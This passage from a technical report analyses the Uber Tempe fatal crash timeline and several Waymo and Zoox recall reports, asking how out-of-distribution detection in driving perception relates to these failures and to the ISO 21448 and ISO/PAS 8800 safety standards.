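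The table gives the NTSB's timeline. The last column adds the closest match among the eight object types described earlier. A person is a foreground object, so only the first four types apply. She is type 1 or 3 if the detector reports her, and type 2 or 4 if it misses her. Telling 1 from 3, or 2 from 4, would require knowing the training data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Closest type |
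|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 1 or 3 |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR, as in all later rows) | Stationary | 2 or 4 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 1 or 3 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 1 or 3 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 1 or 3 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 1 or 3 |
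| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path | 2 or 4 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | 1 or 3 |

"Other" is only a loose match, because the system still detected her position. A detector with only the three known classes might not have drawn a box around her.

Sparse data may explain the early errors. By the earlier estimate for a 64-beam scanner, a person about 100 m away returns only about nine points. But the system still changed the pedestrian's class from bicycle to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was less than 30 m away and the same estimate gives around a hundred points.

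The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In its description of the crash, the NTSB says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But in its analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, which is a fault in path prediction. If her location did affect the classification, an OOD method that compared her shape with those of known pedestrians might have found nothing unusual.

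### How the "other" label made the prediction worse

The "other" label was a crude form of OOD detection. The system first applied it 5.2 seconds before impact, early enough to stop, but responded by treating a walking person as stationary.

The consequences were clearest 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, even though she was crossing from the SUV's left to its right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

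A more accurate OOD score would not have fixed this design. If flagging an object changes its class to "unknown" and erases its previous positions, a score that repeatedly crosses the threshold will keep erasing them. Keeping the existing class and track and adding a warning to them would avoid the problem.

A correct path prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 46 m away, would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, stopping from 72 km/h takes about 42 m. The system only needed to recognize that the pedestrian was moving into the SUV's lane, even if it did not identify her as a pedestrian.

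### The failures after detection

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies because the company feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The SUV hit her at about 63 km/h.

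This is an example of how false alarms can make a vehicle less safe. An OOD method that often flags ordinary road users could likewise lead engineers to delay or weaken the vehicle's response to a flag.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

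The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It also faults Uber's safety culture and poor oversight of operators, and says drug use may have impaired the pedestrian's judgement.

Uber then changed the system to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, to consider that pedestrians might jaywalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Both classification and prediction had improved, so the simulation doesn't separate their effects.

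### Recalls involving unusual objects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes recall reports written by manufacturers. In several of them, manufacturers describe driverless taxis that had trouble with unusual objects or situations, and they place the fault at different stages of the driving system.

In December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle and sticking out into the taxi's lane. A second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup a few minutes later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo blames an incorrect prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. A pickup is an ordinary object, so an OOD score based on the shape inside its bounding box might not have flagged it. The second collision also shows that vehicles running the same software can repeat the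 same error.

In May 2024, a Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such collisions could occur when the perception system gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The report doesn't define the score, but it presumably estimates how harmful a collision would be. The system must have detected an object to score it, so the error Waymo describes was in assessing the pole, not in detecting it.

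A detector trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians should ignore poles as background. This is harmless only if another part of the driving system keeps the vehicle from hitting them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo vehicles and gates, chains or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. None caused injuries. Waymo attributes each collision to either how its system detected the object or how it responded, but does not specify which.

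A chain can be hard to detect simply because it is thin. If the 64-beam scanner described earlier had evenly spaced beams, they would be about 15 cm apart vertically at 20 m, so a level chain 2 cm thick could lie between two beams and return very few points, or none. However, Waymo's vehicles use different sensors, and the report doesn't say whether this happened.

**A person lying beside the vehicle.** In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi company Zoox reports that a stopped or very slow vehicle could, in rare situations, start driving again while no longer detecting a person lying right next to it. This loss of detection resembles type 4, or type 2 if the training data contained enough people lying down, and an OOD method would have no box to score.

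Two Waymo recalls from 2026, over floods and construction zones, concern whole situations more than single objects. In April, a taxi without passengers detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h, but slowed down instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) therefore points to a problem with planning rather than detection.

In May, seven Waymo vehicles entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the vehicles failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Cones are a labeled class in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, so a detector trained on either dataset could classify each cone correctly while the vehicle still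 failed to detect that the lane was closed. As part of the remedy, the vehicles now slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

OOD scores for boxes are meant to catch cases where the system detects an object but assigns it the wrong class. No manufacturer blames that error alone in any of these six recalls. The Tempe crash comes closer, but even there the wrong class contributed mostly through its effect on the path prediction.

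### Why these records cannot give error rates

Crash and recall records list failures but rarely include how often vehicles handled the same situation correctly. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains would be a failure rate of 1.6% if its vehicles had encountered 1,000 of them, but 0.0016% if they had encountered a million. The gates-and-chains report gives the number of recalled vehicles, 1,212, but not the number of encounters. Recorded-hazard datasets such as STU include both the objects a method detects and those it misses, so researchers can calculate its miss rate.

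The records probably also underrepresent needless braking for harmless objects, such as a bike rack mistaken for a pedestrian. Such braking usually causes no crash, and if another car hits the vehicle from behind, the record may describe only the rear-end collision. Another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode. The NTSB didn't specify in its summary whether any of these collisions followed an unnecessary stop.

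Detector scores are also missing. The Tempe timeline lists classes and predicted paths, but not how confident the system was in each class. The recall reports on the pickup, the pole, the gates and the two 2026 situations contain no detector scores. Their field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked "not reported", so the only information about the cause is in the manufacturer's description of the defect. Without these scores, an outside researcher can't calculate whether maximum softmax or another OOD score would have flagged the object.

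Calling any of these cases "out of distribution" is an interpretation, because the records do not describe the training data. The NTSB treats pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks as a risk that Uber should have anticipated. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers. A woman pushing a bicycle across the road may still have been rare in the training data.

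### Safety standards for unknown situations

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because an algorithm misinterprets a scene. The Tempe crash fits this description, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Under the standard, manufacturers should look for dangerous situations they have not yet identified, reduce the risk from known and unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

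ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers that follow it derive safety requirements for the AI components, check whether the training and test data are suitable, and provide evidence that the risk from wrong outputs is acceptably low. If a manufacturer relies on OOD detection, this evidence would need to include how often the method misses unusual objects, how often it flags ordinary ones, and how the vehicle responds in each case.
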